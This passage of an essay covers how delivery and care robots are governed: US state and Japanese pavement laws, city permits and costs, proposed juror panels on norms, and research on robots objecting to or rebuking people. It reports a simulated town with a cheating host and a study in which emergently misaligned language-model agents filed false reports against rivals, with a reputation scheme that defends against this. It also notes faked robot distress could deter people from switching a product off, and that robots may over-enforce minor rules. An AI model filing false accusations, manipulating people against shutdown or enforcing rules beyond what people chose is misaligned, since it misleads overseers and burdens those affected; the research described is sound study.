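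The agents did little to protect themselves. The two victimised organisations filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded. No agent proposed expelling any of the cheating host's agents.

When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing. Two of the researchers designed the system that keeps this record and all three designed its rules, and the result follows largely from how they set up the test. But the problem is real, because if a pedestrian says that a robot hit her, the company may have the only recording. Requiring the company to keep the footage and give it to an independent investigator would solve most of this problem without new technology.

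### The rules on the pavement

Lawmakers have mostly settled who answers for a delivery robot's traffic offences. Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* (2019), the business that operates the robot, not the customer who orders a delivery, counts as its operator when officials assess whether the robot has obeyed traffic law. An employee who takes control of a robot for purposes outside the job becomes its operator, much as the resident who misused the care robot gets the blame. The Iowa Code's *Areas of operation* (2023) makes the operator guilty of a simple misdemeanour if the robot goes too fast or enters an area where it isn't allowed.

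Texas and Florida also require at least $100,000 of liability insurance and a marker on each robot showing an identifying number and contact details. Saunderson wants social machines to disclose who controls them, what their objectives are, what methods they may use and what data they can access. The marker covers only the first of these, but a pedestrian can use it to find somebody to complain to.

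The rules for robots on pavements vary by place. The Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2024) give a robot on a pavement the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must give way to human pedestrians. The New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* use almost the same words, and add that the police can enforce traffic laws. In Japan, a 2023 amendment to the Road Traffic Act lets remotely operated robots use pavements if they give way to pedestrians and the operator has notified the local public safety commission.

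Speed limits vary more. A collision's energy rises with the square of the speed, so for robots of equal weight the limits compare as follows:

| | Top speed on pavements | Energy at that speed, compared with Iowa |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3.7 mph (6 km/h) | 0.4 |
| Iowa | 6 mph | 1 |
| Texas | 10 mph | 2.8 |
| Pennsylvania | 12 mph | 4 |

The Pennsylvania figure comes from Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*. The article also reports that the state allows robots of up to 550 pounds, while Washington state's limit is 120. Pedestrian and accessibility groups opposed the Pennsylvania law, as did the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers.

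Most complaints about delivery robots concern obstruction, and the laws on this are vague. Texas, Florida and New Hampshire all say that a robot must not "unreasonably" interfere with pedestrians. Whether stopping for half a minute outside a busy café is unreasonable is debatable. The answer presumably depends on what people there expect of someone who stops on a pavement, so these laws rely on local norms rather than replacing them. To comply with Florida's law, a robot in Miami would have to learn how people there use a pavement.

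### State, city or common room?

The people who know those expectations best often have the least power over the robots. A Texas city may lower the robots' speed limit on its pavements, but not below 7 mph, so it could not adopt Iowa's limit even if all its residents wanted to. But a Wisconsin bill, in the version described by the Wisconsin Legislature (2017), would have let the authority in control of a pavement ban robots from it. Toronto's city council voted to ban them from its pavements in December 2021, after disability advocates raised concerns.

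Companies have a fair case for uniform rules about hardware. Serve operates in dozens of cities and could hardly build different brakes and lights for each. The case is much weaker for speed limits and no-go areas, because a robot can look these up by location, as a satnav does. It would make sense for national or state law to set standards for brakes, insurance and liability, for cities to decide where and how fast robots may go, and for a nursing home's residents to decide about the armchair.

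Cities need money to enforce their own rules, though. In November, *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that the county was considering speed limits and restrictions on idling and on where robots could go. Three weeks later, according to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026), commissioners learned that regulating the robots would cost more than the fees would raise, which the county's code forbids. The plan stalled because of this cost rather than because of how people want robots to behave.

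Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes some cities' interest in sharing revenue and data with robot operators to improve pavements. That could help wheelchair users more than a ban would, if the money were spent on ramps and repairs. But a city that depends on income from robots has a reason to overlook their faults, so it would do better to charge operators for the space their robots take up than to take a share of the profits.

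Chicago allows robots temporarily under an Emerging Business Permit, whose terms two city departments jointly manage, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. Under the plan described by the City of Chicago (2022), the permit lasts two years and cannot be renewed. The transportation department wants to know whether robots can replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", CBS News reports. A temporary permit seems sensible while people are still working out what to expect of the robots. It also gives the companies a reason to cooperate with the city. When the robots broke the bus shelters, the two departments contacted both companies to find out what had happened, according to GovTech.

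Private lawsuits are another way to hold companies to account. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy violations* reports two class actions from October 2026 that accuse the companies of illegally collecting people's biometric information. Courts can award compensation for such harms if the plaintiffs prove them, but people are unlikely to sue over minor breaches of social norms, such as a robot dawdling in a doorway.

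### Rulings that a machine could look up

Some researchers want to give AI systems an equivalent of the managers and courts that people turn to when norms don't settle a question. A city or a trade association would convene a citizens' assembly or a panel of jurors, and developers would not choose its members. The panel would write down the community's standards and rule on example cases. Developers could train models on those rulings, and a robot could submit a question it couldn't resolve and get an answer within moments. Hard cases would go to human jurors or to software that predicts what the jurors would decide.

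Suppose an AI agent buys stock for a shop, and people on social media accuse one of the shop's suppliers of not paying taxes. The agent could check an official register to see whether a court has found the supplier guilty. The jurors would decide whether an accusation alone is reason enough to drop the supplier.

Having a panel rule on the norms has advantages over having each robot guess them. Everyone can read the rulings, including the people they affect, and the panel can change one without waiting for robots to notice that behaviour has shifted. Compliance would also be easier to measure, because an auditor could check a robot's logs against the rulings and count the breaches, including those nobody noticed at the time.

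A panel of jurors could review only a small share of the questions robots might raise. If each of 800 delivery robots met 20 doubtful situations a day, they would raise 16,000 questions. A panel that decided 40 cases a day would hear one in 400, and software would answer the rest. If the software's answers matched the jurors' 95% of the time, about 800 a day would be wrong. Many questions would be repeats, so the panel could settle far more than 40 by picking the most common ones, but software would handle most of the unusual cases, where robots most need advice.

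A panel also wouldn't help a robot that didn't realise there was something to ask. An assembly would be excessive for a matter as small as the armchair. Staff could instead write "window chair: Mrs Patel" in a notebook at the nurses' station, which the robot would check every morning.

Whoever runs such an institution would have a lot of influence. The cheating host in the simulated town shows what could happen if an operator ran it, and a city that wanted to please operators might run it no better. The panel's independence would matter at least as much as the quality of its software. Somebody would also have to pay for the panel, and Miami-Dade could not fund even a few rules about idling.

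### Agents that report each other

Supporters of these institutions also want AI agents to help punish those who ignore the rulings, but an agent with the power to punish can misuse it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated groups of language model agents that competed to sell products on social media, win users for a chatbot service, or catch fish in a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the first version a single report removed the accused.

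Half the agents in each group were misbehaving models. Some had been trained on examples of bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting anyone, but they still filed false reports against their rivals. In the marketing and chatbot groups, well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the others. In the fishing group, the same models reported mostly real offenders, probably because a rival's overfishing left them fewer fish to catch later.

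The most reliable remedy that Ye and Steinhardt found gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k·f(f + 1)/2)

where v is the number of its reports that a checking program upheld, f is the number that the program rejected, and k sets how severe the penalty is. The term f(f + 1)/2 makes each false report more damaging than the one before. With k at 3, a new agent starts at 67%, and falls to 33% after one false report and 17% after two. An agent that files ten true reports and ten false ones ends up at 7%. If true and false reports counted equally, it would keep 52% and could go on hiding false accusations among true ones.

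An agent's reputation determines how much its next report counts. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but it takes four reports from agents with a reputation of 17%. This method ranked first or second among five methods in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and misbehaving agent.

A nursing home should not weigh people's complaints by their reputation for accurate reporting. A resident with dementia might report a theft every day for a month and be right only on the last day, when her reputation would be close to zero. Unlike a software agent, she is still entitled to a hearing after repeated false reports.

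### Robots that tell people off

Malle and Scheutz see a social obstacle to robots rebuking people. People will regard robots as low in status, and people of low status aren't always free to criticise others, so a robot will sometimes have to keep quiet unless somebody is in danger. A robot could also upset the people around it by calmly announcing that a man deserved "a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child, because they expect a serious wrong to provoke some outrage. But if it sounded outraged, they might well think it was faking.

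A robot's well-meant intervention can make an atmosphere worse. Malte Jung, Nikolas Martelaro and Pamela Hinds (2015) had 57 teams solve a problem with a robot present, while someone secretly working for the researchers attacked a team member. When the attack was personal and the robot tried to repair the damage, the teams sensed more conflict than when it stayed silent. The researchers think the robot's response made the breach harder to ignore. That could be useful against bullying, which groups too often overlook, but unhelpful in a minor quarrel, such as one about the television.

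Robots seem more justified in objecting to orders they are given than in reprimanding people. Like a colleague who declines to help, a robot needs no special status to object. In an experiment by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2014), people ordered a humanoid robot to knock down a tower it had built, and they became less willing to go through with it when the robot protested and showed distress. The distress was only a display, however, and a company could use the same trick to discourage people from switching its product off.

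Robots may enforce norms too much. People let most small breaches pass because objecting is awkward and may start an argument, but a robot doesn't have these reasons to hold back. If the residents of a home break its minor rules a hundred times a day and object to ten of the breaches, a robot that objected to all hundred would make enforcement ten times stricter without anyone having chosen that. To catch every breach, it would also have to watch everybody all the time.

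Malle and Scheutz think that robots could strengthen ethical standards in teams such as the police or the military, once they have earned enough trust to monitor people there. The case is strongest where breaches are serious and colleagues are afraid to report them. In a nursing home, a robot that sees a carer hit a resident should alert somebody with the power to act, and a person should then review the evidence. The robot can also refuse to serve tea out of turn, as it would any other improper request. Other enforcement is better left to the residents, who know when the purpose of a rule, which Arnold and Scheutz call the spirit of a norm, allows an exception. A robot that enforced the tea queue strictly would reprimand even the man with the tremor.
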